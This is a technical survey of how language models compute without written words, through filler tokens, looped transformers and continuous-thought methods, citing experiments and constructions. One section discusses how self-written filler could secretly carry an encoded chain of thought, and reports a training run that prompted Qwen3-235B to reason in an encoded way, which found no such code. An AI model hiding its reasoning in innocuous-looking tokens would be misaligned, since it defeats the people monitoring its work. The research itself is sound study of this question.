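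Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting filler had raised the model's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%, and with the block the score was still 60.7%. The blocked positions had no access to the question, so the model could not have used them to work on it. The researchers suggest that the filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention or how the positions were numbered. The gain was small, and the result may not hold for Opus 4.5, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Still, a higher score with filler is not enough to show that a model computed something in it.

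### What two models compute over the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of question, each requiring an intermediate value to reach the answer.

| Task | Example | Intermediate value | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54%, 72% | not reported |
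| Two facts added | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | Chandigarh | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | *ab* = 51, *da* = 2*ab* − 21; what is 3*da* − 79? | 81 | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% (easier version) |

The filler was dots, ordered numbers or ordered letters, and all three worked about equally well for DeepSeek V3 on the first task. Scrambled sequences scored about ten points lower. On these tasks too, filler before the question did not help. DeepSeek V3 had gained only about two points on Greenblatt's competition problems and had shown no clear gain on the arithmetic, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the task.

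Filler changes how information from the question reaches the answer. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 16%, in layer 40. Most of the rest goes to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, the question's share at that layer drops to 3% or 4%, and the filler receives 13% to 18%. The filler positions attend to the question and to each other. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer.

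The logit lens shows some of the model's intermediate results. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts over ten filler dots, the first number was easiest to read at the earliest dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the lens usually still showed both numbers but not the sum, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

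To test whether a readable value affects the answer, Brauer and colleagues also used 500 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. The researchers replaced the stored keys and values at the filler positions in one run with those from the other. With 100 dots, the model gave the other run's answer in 13% of cases. More often, the swap only made that answer more likely. Its typical rank among all possible tokens rose from 96th to 11th.

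Transplants also worked for values the model computed from the prompt rather than recalled. In the equations task, they changed the answer in 35% of pairs and replaced it with the other run's answer in 6%. The filler affects the answer but is not its only source, since the answer position can also attend to the original question.

The effect also came mainly from certain dots. In one experiment with two facts and 50 dots, the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where the first number was most often readable. This had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler, while transplanting the 41 other positions had little effect. A general shift in attention is unlikely to produce this pattern, so the evidence that these two models compute something over filler is much stronger than the evidence for Qwen3-235B.

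### Recovering the hidden values

These analyses required knowing which values to look for, but Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the values without that knowledge. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers and subtracted each token's average score across all the questions, to remove tokens that score highly whatever the question is. They added up the remaining scores over positions and layers and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then gave this list to another language model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, and asked it what number or concept the list pointed to.

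For questions that the model had answered correctly, the correct value was among the top two guesses 82% to 94% of the time with the better of two such judges, depending on the task and model. In the task with two facts, both numbers had to be among the top two. Without a judge, the correct value or values were among the top two tokens of the relevant kind for 35% to 85% of these questions.

The higher figures depend partly on clues. For DeepSeek V3 and two facts, the judge found both numbers 82% of the time from the full list, but only 36% of the time when the list contained only numbers. The full list often included all or part of the elements' names, which helped the judge choose. When the researchers kept the names but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still got both right 39% of the time, so it must sometimes have worked out the numbers from the names. The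 equations had no such clues, and the figure for them was about 82% with or without a judge.

Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks like these, in which the hidden value is a single number or name and the model has no reason to conceal it. The logit lens misses anything that doesn't correspond to a token and any computation in the pattern of attention. Most of the analysis used compressed versions of the models, but the main results for two facts also held for DeepSeek V3 at its original precision.

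### Steps across layers, not across dots

The equations are the most serial of the four tasks. In the example, the model has to compute 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164 in order, because each number depends on the one before. DeepSeek V3's accuracy nearly doubled on this task, which might suggest that each dot let the model do one more step of the calculation, as the words of a chain of thought can.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to compare 500 questions under three conditions. Without filler, all the values appeared at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values were spread over the dots but appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This suggests that computing over filler resembles an ordinary forward pass with more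 room to compute. The researchers caution that the comparison is visual and covers one task, so it doesn't establish that the model uses different algorithms with filler and with a chain of thought.

The computation over the dots is therefore serial, because the model cannot find 81 before it finds 102, but it was just as serial without the dots. The number of layers still limits the longest possible chain, even if the logit lens is misleading. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the equations without any filler, so it already had enough layers for at least some of these chains.

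In the task with two facts, the program processes all the dots together, and neither number depends on the other. The first number appears at earlier dots than the second, which can give the false impression that the program computes them in sequence.

Filler may still help with a serial problem by letting the model do independent steps in parallel. Suppose that recalling a number takes 20 layers, adding two numbers takes another 20, and one position can recall only one number at a time. At a single position, the model needs 60 layers to recall two numbers and add them. With filler tokens, two positions can recall the numbers at the same time, so 40 layers are enough, because the longest chain of dependent steps is one recall followed by the addition. A model with 50 layers would therefore fail without filler and succeed with it.

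Greenblatt makes the general point that filler cannot overcome the limit set by the number of layers but can help with very serial problems. The 20-layer figures are invented, and nobody has shown that large models gain in this way, but such a gain would fit one of Brauer and colleagues' observations. Without filler, the two recalled numbers are faint and not clearly separated at the answer position, whereas with filler each number has its own group of dots.

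### Filler that the model writes itself

When a model writes its own filler, each token goes back in at the bottom layer, as in a chain of thought. But the token can extend the computation only if the model could have written a different one. If the model always writes 25 dots, a researcher could have put them there in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal describe filler as a chain of thought in which the only symbol allowed is a blank. In Dennett's picture, the wire from mouth to ear would be connected but would always carry the same sound.

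A model that may write up to 100 dots can stop at any of 101 lengths, so its choice of when to stop conveys less than seven bits of information. This choice adds hardly any depth, at least if the model always writes its most likely token. The text before any stopping point is just dots, so a single forward pass over all 100 can compute at every position whether the model would stop there. The first such position gives the length.

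Choosing between two symbols is much more powerful. If a model can write either a dot or a comma at each of 100 positions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to check in parallel. A comma could record a result from the top layer, which the next forward pass could use from the bottom layer up. The text might look like filler to a reader, but it would be an encoded chain of thought carrying information about the problem.

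The experiments so far show no sign of such a code. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 with training in written reasoning, to produce a set amount of filler before solving equations. It complied in 927 of 1,300 attempts, and in those it scored 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 29% without filler. Neither the symbols nor the length could carry information, because the researchers prescribed both and left out replies that did not comply. The gain was about as large as when the researchers supplied the filler. Baherwani and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 scored 82% on multiplication when it wrote the word "pause" itself and 81% when they supplied it.

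Models that write their own filler may also write out reasoning. When Baherwani and colleagues asked models to count, Opus 4.5 included some reasoning in about 60% of its replies and Opus 4.6 in about 90%. The researchers discarded those replies, but the remaining problems were probably easier. Supplying the start of the answer let them prevent the reasoning in Opus 4.5, but they could not do so in Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's apparent gain of 30 points on arithmetic, the largest in the study, is therefore hard to trust.

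Baherwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication by rewarding correct answers, with a prompt that allowed it to "reason in an encoded manner" through its choice and ordering of filler. After training, it scored 73.3% on 10,000 problems when it first wrote random numbers of its own choosing, and 73.2% when it answered immediately. The model evidently did not learn to store useful results in those numbers, though it might have with longer training or a different task.

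## Looped transformers: the same layers applied again and again

Looping lets a model compute more steps in sequence, whereas filler tokens let it do more computation in parallel. The hidden states from one pass through the looped block of layers become the input to the next pass, which can build on them.

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic design in three lines:

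*h*(0) = *P*(*x*)

*h*(*r* + 1) = *F*(*h*(*r*)), for *r* = 0, 1, …, *R* − 1

*y* = *G*(*h*(*R*))

Here *x* is the text so far, and *P* turns it into hidden states, sometimes with a few ordinary layers. *F* is the looped block, which runs *R* times, and *G* turns the final hidden states into scores for the next token. *F* uses the same weights (the numbers learned in training) on every loop, and only the hidden states change. All positions go through the loop together, and attention works as usual within each loop.

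Many designs also supply the original input again on every loop, so the update becomes *h*(*r* + 1) = *F*(*e*, *h*(*r*)), where *e* is the output of *P*. This keeps the question available to the block however much the hidden state has changed.

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of loops, *R*, in advance. Another is to stop when one more loop hardly changes the model's prediction. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a third rule, which uses a learned gate. After each loop, the gate computes the probability of stopping there, given that the model hasn't already stopped. The model stops once the cumulative probability passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 on the first three loops, the cumulative probabilities are 0.1, 0.46 and 0.784, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after the third loop. The researchers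 trained the gate to continue when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction.

In 2018, a year after the transformer appeared, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which applied a single layer repeatedly and learned when to stop at each position. Other researchers soon reused layers too, mainly to make models smaller. In the 2020s, researchers became more interested again in looping as a way for models to reason.

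### Following pointers, one hop per loop

Suppose that eight numbered boxes each contain the number of another box:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The task is to start at box 3 and follow the numbers for four hops. A looped transformer can do this with one layer in its block. The hidden state at the answer position holds the number of the current box, which serves as the query. The box numbers serve as keys and the contents as values. On the first loop, the query 3 matches box 3, and the layer replaces the 3 in the hidden state with the box's contents, 7. The second loop looks up box 7 and gets 1, the third gets 6, and the fourth gets 4, the answer.

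The layer performs the same operation on a different number each time. An ordinary transformer could also follow the pointers one hop per layer, but it would need a separate copy of the lookup in each of four layers. A fifth hop would require a fifth layer, while the looped model would need only another loop. The looped model can also keep a counter in its hidden state, reduce it by one on each loop, and stop changing the box number once the counter reaches zero, so extra loops don't change the result.

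A model can follow pointers faster than one hop per loop if every box updates its own pointer at the same time. Each box then points two hops ahead after one loop and four hops ahead after two, as in the pairing method for permutations. So we can't tell how many steps of reasoning a model has gone through from the number of loops it uses.

### A one-instruction computer built by hand

The same kind of lookup is enough to build a general-purpose computer. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) designed a nine-layer looped transformer that can run any program, given enough memory. They set every weight by hand, so their result doesn't show that a looped transformer would learn to do this through training.

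The computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It takes three addresses, *a*, *b* and *c*. It subtracts the number at *a* from the number at *b* and stores the result at *b*. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction *c*; otherwise it continues with the next instruction. Programmers can express any computation as a list of these instructions, though the list may be long.

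The input to the transformer is a row of vectors in three regions. The first is a scratchpad, where the machine does its work. The second is the memory, in which each vector holds one integer in binary. The third is the program, in which each vector holds one instruction made up of three addresses. An address is a position's number in binary, with −1 in place of 0, so in a row of eight, position 5 (binary 101) has the address (1, −1, 1). The dot product of this address with itself is 3, while its dot product with any other address is 1 or less. Attention can therefore pick out a single position by its address, just as it picked out a box. The scratchpad also holds a program counter, the address of the next instruction to carry out.

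One pass through the nine layers carries out one instruction:

1. Attention finds the instruction at the address in the program counter and copies its three addresses into the scratchpad.
2. Two attention operations fetch the numbers at *a* and *b*.
3. The small networks inside the layers subtract one number from the other.
4. Attention writes the result into the memory at *b*.
5. The network sets a flag to 1 if the result is zero or less, and to 0 otherwise. It then puts the address *c* into the program counter if the flag is 1, or the address of the next instruction if it is 0.
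6. A last layer rounds every entry to −1, 0 or 1. Attention weights are never exactly zero, so each copy is slightly blurred, and the errors would otherwise build up over many loops.

The branching in step 5 needs only simple arithmetic. For an ordinary integer *x*, the flag is

*f* = 1 − max(0, *x*) + max(0, *x* − 1)

which is 1 when *x* is zero or negative and 0 when *x* is 1 or more. A similar formula works on binary digits. If *u* is an entry in the address of the next instruction and *v* is the corresponding entry in *c*, the new entry in the program counter is

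2 max(0, *u* − *f*) + 2 max(0, *v* − (1 − *f*)) − 1

When *f* is 1, the first term vanishes and the rest equals *v*. When *f* is 0, the second term vanishes and the rest equals *u*.

A three-line program shows how the parts work together. Instruction 1 subtracts one from a number *x* and jumps to instruction 3 if the result is zero or less. Instruction 2 subtracts zero from zero, which always sends the program back to instruction 1. Instruction 3 ends the program by jumping to itself without changing anything in memory, so further loops have no effect. The program reaches instruction 3 after five loops through the same nine layers if *x* starts at 3, and after 199 loops if *x* starts at 100.

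Giannou and colleagues also replaced the subtraction with a choice of other functions. With 13 layers, the machine could invert matrices or train a small neural network on data in the input. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) describes another network constructed by hand, which runs the same instruction with 23 looped layers and no attention.

The machine carries out one instruction at a time on hardware that updates all positions at once, and it uses no words in its working. Besides having a different origin from a language model, it has a scratchpad that can read from positions later in the row, whereas a language model attends only backwards. Giannou and colleagues suggest that large models might contain similar subroutines, but caution that their design has nothing in common with how developers train such models.

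### What trained models gain from looping

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi and colleagues, 2025) compared looped language models with ordinary ones. In the results that Le and colleagues reproduce, a 12-layer block run twice averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for a model with 24 different layers. Both had trained on 250 billion tokens. Smaller blocks lost most or all of this advantage. Compared with the 24-layer model, eight layers run three times scored 0.9 points lower, six layers run four times scored 0.5 points higher, and four layers run six times scored 4.5 points lower.

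All the looped models did better than models that ran the same block only once. But the 12-layer looped model was worse than the 24-layer model at predicting ordinary text, perhaps because this task depends more on stored knowledge and the looped model had fewer weights to store it in.

Adding more loops also brings diminishing returns. Saunshi and colleagues looped a four-layer block up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the depth, so going from 8 to 16 layers helped about as much as going from 16 to 32. They found the same pattern in models whose layers were all different.

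Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a larger model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers before the loop, four in the loop and two after it, so with 32 loops its depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The loop starts from random numbers and receives the input again on each pass. During training, the researchers varied the number of loops at random, averaging about 32, so that the model would work with different amounts of computation.

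An earlier attempt at training Huginn failed because the model learned to ignore the hidden state from the previous loop. It did all its useful computation in one pass, so it predicted text equally well with one loop and with 32.

Looping did improve the final model's results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model solved none with one loop and 34.8% with 32, writing out its working in both cases. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that used the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8K and the single-pass model 1.8%. The gap was proportionally smaller on science questions that mainly test recall, where they scored 80.6% and 73.2%. Since the looped model ran 132 layers and the single-pass model eight, the comparison shows that extra computation helps, but not that looping is better than adding layers.

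Zhu and colleagues trained the Ouro models on far more text, 7.7 trillion tokens. One model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, the other has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, and both run all their layers four times. The researchers started with eight loops but reduced the number when training became unstable. The smaller Ouro scored 78.9% on GSM8K, while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters, scored 72.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller Ouro scored 67% and Qwen3-4B scored 73%.

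Experiments with much smaller models suggest that looping helps a model combine information but doesn't increase how much it can store. When Zhu and colleagues trained models to memorise invented biographies, the models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. In another test, models worked out nested arithmetic expressions with 24 operations, without writing any steps. A model with two layers scored 7.5%, one with 12 layers scored 34.8%, and one with two layers looped six times scored 78.0%. The looped model ran as many layers as the 12-layer model, so its gain over that model did not come from extra depth. One possible reason is that these expressions repeat the same kind of operation, which a looped model has to learn only once.

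Newer looped models also gain most from the second loop. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) presents Koi-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters and can run with one to four loops. The table shows its score on a composite index of benchmarks next to percentages for two Ouro models. Ouro-Thinking is a version further trained in written reasoning.

| Loops | Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, olympiad problems | Koi-4B, index |
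|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 19.0 | 18 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 68.6 | 26 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 28 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 76.4 | 29 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | – |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.3 | – |

The low scores with one loop exaggerate the benefit of looping, at least for Ouro. Its developers trained it to finish in four loops, so stopping after one cuts its computation short, and an ordinary model of the same size can do much better. Koi-4B with one loop, by contrast, did about as well as an ordinary model of its size. Ouro's scores fall beyond four loops, so it has not learned a step that it can repeat indefinitely.

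Koi-4B also wrote about a third fewer tokens with four loops than with one, and it scored higher. This suggests that loops can replace some written reasoning.

*Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports stable training with nine loops in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and describes two as the usual number for models of this type. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each extra loop delays the output by the time of a full pass through the block. It also takes more memory, because standard software stores separate keys and values for each loop.

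### Replacing the written steps

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents LOTUS, a method that replaces the whole chain of thought by combining looping with filler. LOTUS inserts a fixed number of filler positions between the question and the answer, divided into one block for each expected step of the solution. The model then processes all these positions together several times, each time adding the hidden states from the previous loop to the original filler vectors. After the last loop, it writes the answer.

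Training uses written solutions. The hidden state at each extra position is trained to predict a particular token in the solution, such as the third token of the second step. A second objective rewards the correct final answer. When the model answers a new question, it never turns these hidden states into tokens.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS came within one percentage point of written reasoning on GSM8K. It completed the reasoning stage 2.5 times faster than a model that wrote its steps as short mathematical expressions, and 6.9 times faster than one that wrote them in sentences. Fan and colleagues report that earlier methods of reasoning without words fell behind written reasoning in models above 1 billion parameters. Both the looping and the step-by-step targets were necessary.

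The model is faster because it works on all the steps at once, so its reasoning time depends on the number of loops rather than the number of written tokens. School mathematics problems seem to need less serial depth than a written solution provides, so these results do not show that a few loops could replace a long chain of thought on harder problems.

### What successive loops compute

Huginn used both loops and written reasoning to get its results on GSM8K. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made it answer immediately, without written reasoning. It solved 3.1% of the problems with four loops, 4.9% with 32, and 4.6% with 256. Looping gave it a very long chain of layers, but it did not use them to work through the problems silently.

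Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps inside the loops. They analysed 67 short sums that Huginn had answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They decoded the hidden states with the logit lens and with a variant that first runs them through Huginn's last two layers. If the model worked step by step across loops, the 6 should become readable before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops, with the 7 generally ahead. In most examples the order reversed at around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model was revising its answer.

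This is weak evidence against hidden steps, and Lu and colleagues do not rule them out. Two small operations might fit into a single pass through the block's four layers and so not appear on separate loops. The lenses were also unreliable. At the last layer of the block, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the other lens produced digits from the same hidden state. Huginn also got only 19% of these sums right, so it may not have learned a good method for them.

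Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined how much the hidden states change from loop to loop. In three of the four models they studied, including Huginn, the states quickly approached a fixed point, a state that the block leaves unchanged (*F*(*h*) = *h*). In the fourth, Ouro, the states kept drifting. Because the layers within the block differ from one another, a model that has settled still goes through a cycle of states, which is the same on every loop.

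Once a model reaches a fixed point, further loops add layers but contribute nothing to the answer. Huginn's useful computation can therefore be shorter than the 132 layers it runs. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's accuracy on a set of hard science questions stopped improving after about 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no solved examples, but kept improving until about 32 loops when the prompt contained 25 to 50 examples.

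However, a model can reason step by step and still settle down, since a fixed point shows only that the computation has finished. The one-instruction computer also reaches a fixed point when its program ends, and the pointer-follower reaches one when its counter gets to zero.

Blayney and colleagues also found that each loop tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, such as mixing information between positions and then refining a prediction. Huginn, however, did not closely resemble any ordinary model they compared it with. The repeated stages could mean that each loop revises a complete draft of the answer, or that each loop takes the next step towards it. The one-instruction computer, for example, fetches, subtracts, writes and branches on every loop while working through different instructions. Measurements of where attention goes cannot distinguish the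 two cases without evidence about what the hidden states contain.

Geiping and colleagues found that the hidden states of most tokens settled, but some, such as the state for the number 3 in a problem about a three-egg omelette, circled in a regular orbit. Others drifted steadily in one direction, which the researchers suggest the model could use to count loops. The researchers did not alter these states to see whether the answer depended on them.

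An experiment by Kohli and colleagues, which Le and colleagues summarise, gives better evidence for a repeatable step. A four-layer block trained with eight loops on problems with up to 12 hops could solve some problems with more hops when it ran for more loops. A model that had learned something like the pointer lookup would do this, though the result doesn't show how many hops the block made per loop.

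In LOTUS, the logit lens recovers most of the written steps after the last loop, and sometimes valid alternative steps that were absent from the training solution. Training pushed the hidden states towards the written steps, so it's not surprising that those steps are readable. All the steps also become readable at the same time, which leaves open whether the model worked them out in order over the loops.

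Later tokens depend on what the later loops produce. Zhu and colleagues tried to save memory by keeping only one loop's keys and values for each token that Ouro wrote. The smaller model's score on GSM8K stayed at 78.9% when they kept those from the last loop, but fell to 18.7% when they kept those from the first.

The second arrangement also lets the first loop at a new token read vectors from the last loop at earlier tokens, so results can move from late in one forward pass to early in the next without being turned into a word. Huginn can do something similar without special training, by starting its loop from the previous token's final hidden state instead of random numbers. It then settles one or two loops sooner on average.

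## Continuous thoughts: feeding back a vector instead of a word

Continuous thoughts add steps in sequence, as written words do, but the program feeds back the top-layer hidden state itself instead of a word.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model from writing to latent mode, which works as follows:

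1. A forward pass over the question and the marker produces a top-layer hidden state, *h*₁.
2. Instead of picking a word, Coconut uses *h*₁ itself as the input at the next position.
3. The next forward pass produces *h*₂, which becomes the input after that, and so on.
4. A second marker ends latent mode, and the model writes its answer in words.

The researchers fixed the number of thoughts in advance, though letting a small classifier decide when to stop worked about as well. They used GPT-2, which has 12 layers, so six thoughts allow a chain of seven passes, or 7 × 12 = 84 layers.

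A model trained on text has never received such inputs, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues taught it with a curriculum that removes written steps a few at a time. For example, the written solution to a problem might be 5 × 4 = 20, then 20 + 6 = 26, then 26 ÷ 2 = 13. The model first learns to write all three steps. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the other two. Then four replace the first two steps, and finally six replace all three. Training rewards the model only for the text that remains, so the first two vectors don't have to represent "20", as long as they help the model write what comes next.

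The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, such as "Every yumpus is a rempus". In ProsQA, the harder set, the model has to find which of two categories something belongs to, and many chains of statements don't lead to the answer.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
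| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Curriculum with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Curriculum with nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

GPT-2 was already old and tiny in 2024, so these scores are dated, but the comparisons between methods are still useful. Continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by ten points on GSM8K. Since pause tokens add no depth, this suggests that the model gained from the extra steps in sequence.

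Coconut's best-known result is its lead of almost 20 points over written reasoning on ProsQA. A model trained with the same curriculum but without the continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, so most of the lead came from the training. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic puzzles.

### CODI and soft thinking

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept Coconut's feedback loop but replaced the curriculum with distillation, which normally trains one model to imitate another. In CODI, the same model is both teacher and student. As the teacher, it learns to write out a solution and then the answer. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A small network adjusts each thought before it goes back into the model.

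The student learns from the teacher at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". By then, the teacher's hidden states reflect the whole written solution. The training penalises the average difference between the two sets of hidden states at the colon,

(1/*M*) Σₗ |*h*ₗ(teacher) − *h*ₗ(student)|

where *l* runs over the model's *M* layers. The student is free to use its six vectors in any way that brings it to a similar state just before the answer. The researchers also removed the last step from the teacher's solutions. Otherwise the teacher could have copied the answer from that step, and its hidden states at the colon would have said little about the reasoning.

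CODI closed most of the gap with written reasoning on GSM8K. With GPT-2, it scored 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning. With a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6%. CODI answered 2.7 times faster than a model that wrote its steps as bare mathematical expressions, and 5.9 times faster than one that wrote sentences.

Soft thinking needs no training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, feed back a mixture of word vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives to the words:

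*e*(next) = Σₖ *p*ₖ *e*ₖ

If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6, "multiply" 0.3 and "subtract" 0.1, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.3 times the vector for "multiply" plus 0.1 times the vector for "subtract". The model can process this mixture without further training because it lies among the word vectors the model was trained on. A raw hidden state is less like its usual inputs, particularly in models above about 7 billion parameters, which normally use one table to turn input words into vectors and another to score possible output words. Mixtures can still eventually make a model repeat itself, so Zhang and colleagues end the reasoning early once the model has been confident for several steps in a row.

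They reported that soft thinking raised the average score of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, from 83.8% to 86.3% on four benchmarks while using 12% fewer tokens. They suggested that a mixture lets the model explore several lines of reasoning at once.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with the same software. Averaged over eight benchmarks, soft thinking scored 2 to 6 points lower than ordinary sampling for each of the three models tested. On one competition used in both studies, QwQ-32B scored 83.3% with soft thinking in the first study and 76.7% in the second. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems, and small gains on such tests are weak evidence.

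Wu and colleagues also looked for the parallel lines of reasoning. At each step, they compared the model's prediction from the mixture with its predictions from the most likely word alone and from the second most likely alone. The mixture usually gave almost the same prediction as the most likely word. With a mixture of 60% one word and 40% another, the logit lens showed traces of both continuations in the first two or three layers, after which the less likely one faded. In effect, the model was still choosing a single word, always the most likely one. Adding randomness to the mixture weights improved the scores, which fits this diagnosis.

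So a model won't necessarily pursue several alternatives just because a vector can represent them. QwQ-32B had learned only from inputs that each represented a single word, whereas Coconut and CODI train the model on its own vectors.

### How much a vector can carry

The usual argument for continuous thoughts is that a word carries much less information than a vector. With DeepSeek V3's vocabulary of about 129,000, a token carries at most log₂ 129,000 ≈ 17 bits, and less if some tokens are likelier than others. According to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), the model's vectors have 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a vector has 7,168 × 16 = 114,688 bits, as much as about 6,750 tokens. DeepSeek V3 feeds back words, so the comparison only illustrates the sizes involved. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) does the same calculation for vectors of 2,560 numbers and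 gets a ratio of about 2,700 to one.

These are figures for storage, and the amount of information that a model can use may be far smaller. A thermometer that displays ten decimal places doesn't provide ten digits of information if it is only accurate to half a degree. Similarly, if two hidden states differ in the last bits of a few numbers, the next forward pass will probably treat them alike. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) therefore gives the capacity of *m* vectors as

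*m* × *d*(eff) × log₂ *B*

where *d*(eff) is the number of directions in the vector that can vary usefully, and *B* is the number of levels that can be told apart in each. With 100 such directions and two levels in each, one vector carries 100 bits, or about six tokens' worth. The paper adds that the usable amount also depends on how well one part of the system encodes the information and another part reads it.

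A continuous thought also adds no facts about the question, since the model computes it from the question. It is useful because later passes don't have to repeat that work. Even in a written chain of thought, the stored keys and values bypass the 17-bit limit, but they carry information only to higher layers.

### Searching a graph in superposition

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind Ouro) works out a case in which a vector holds many alternatives. The problem is a more abstract version of ProsQA. The input lists the arrows of a graph, a starting node and two candidate nodes, and the model must pick the candidate that can be reached from the starting node by following the arrows.

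One example graph has seven nodes and the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→F. The start is A and the candidates are F and G. The answer is F, because the path A→C→E→F leads there and no arrow leads to G.

Zhu and colleagues constructed a transformer with two layers that solves any such problem up to a given size. Each node has its own vector, at right angles to all the others and of length one. A thought that holds several nodes is simply the sum of their vectors, scaled back to length one. If *V*(*c*) is the set of nodes within *c* arrows of the start, the thought after *c* steps is

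*t*(*c*) = (1/√|*V*(*c*)|) Σ *u*(*v*), summed over every node *v* in *V*(*c*)

The vector is a superposition of the nodes that the paths have reached, rather than of the paths themselves, because it doesn't record which route led to which node.

The first layer collects each arrow's source and target at a single position. In the second layer, the current thought is the query, the sources are the keys and the targets are the values. After one step the thought contains A, B and C, so it matches all four arrows that leave A, B or C, and attention returns those arrows' targets.

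If attention divides equally among those four arrows, each target gains a weight of 0.25. A, B and C already had 0.58 each, so A stays at 0.58, B and C rise to 0.83, and D and E get 0.25. F has almost no weight, because the arrow to F starts at E, which was not yet in the thought. The small network in the layer then sets every weight above a threshold to the same value and the rest to zero, which removes any traces of other nodes.

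| Thought | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

To answer, the model compares the last thought with the two candidates. The match is 0.41 for F and 0 for G.

A written search has to name nodes one at a time. With luck, the model writes C, E, F and finishes in three steps. If it starts with B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back to A and try C. It could also list all five reachable nodes, B, C, D, E and F. Continuous thoughts save few steps on such a small graph, but if every node led to three new ones, four thoughts could cover 120 nodes that a written list would have to name individually.

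In general, the construction needs as many thoughts as the graph's diameter *D*, roughly the largest number of arrows on a shortest route between two nodes. For a word-writing transformer with a fixed number of layers, the best known method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² for a graph of *n* nodes, though Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has proved that such a transformer needs that many. The construction also gives every node in the vocabulary its own direction, so the vectors need more dimensions as the vocabulary grows.

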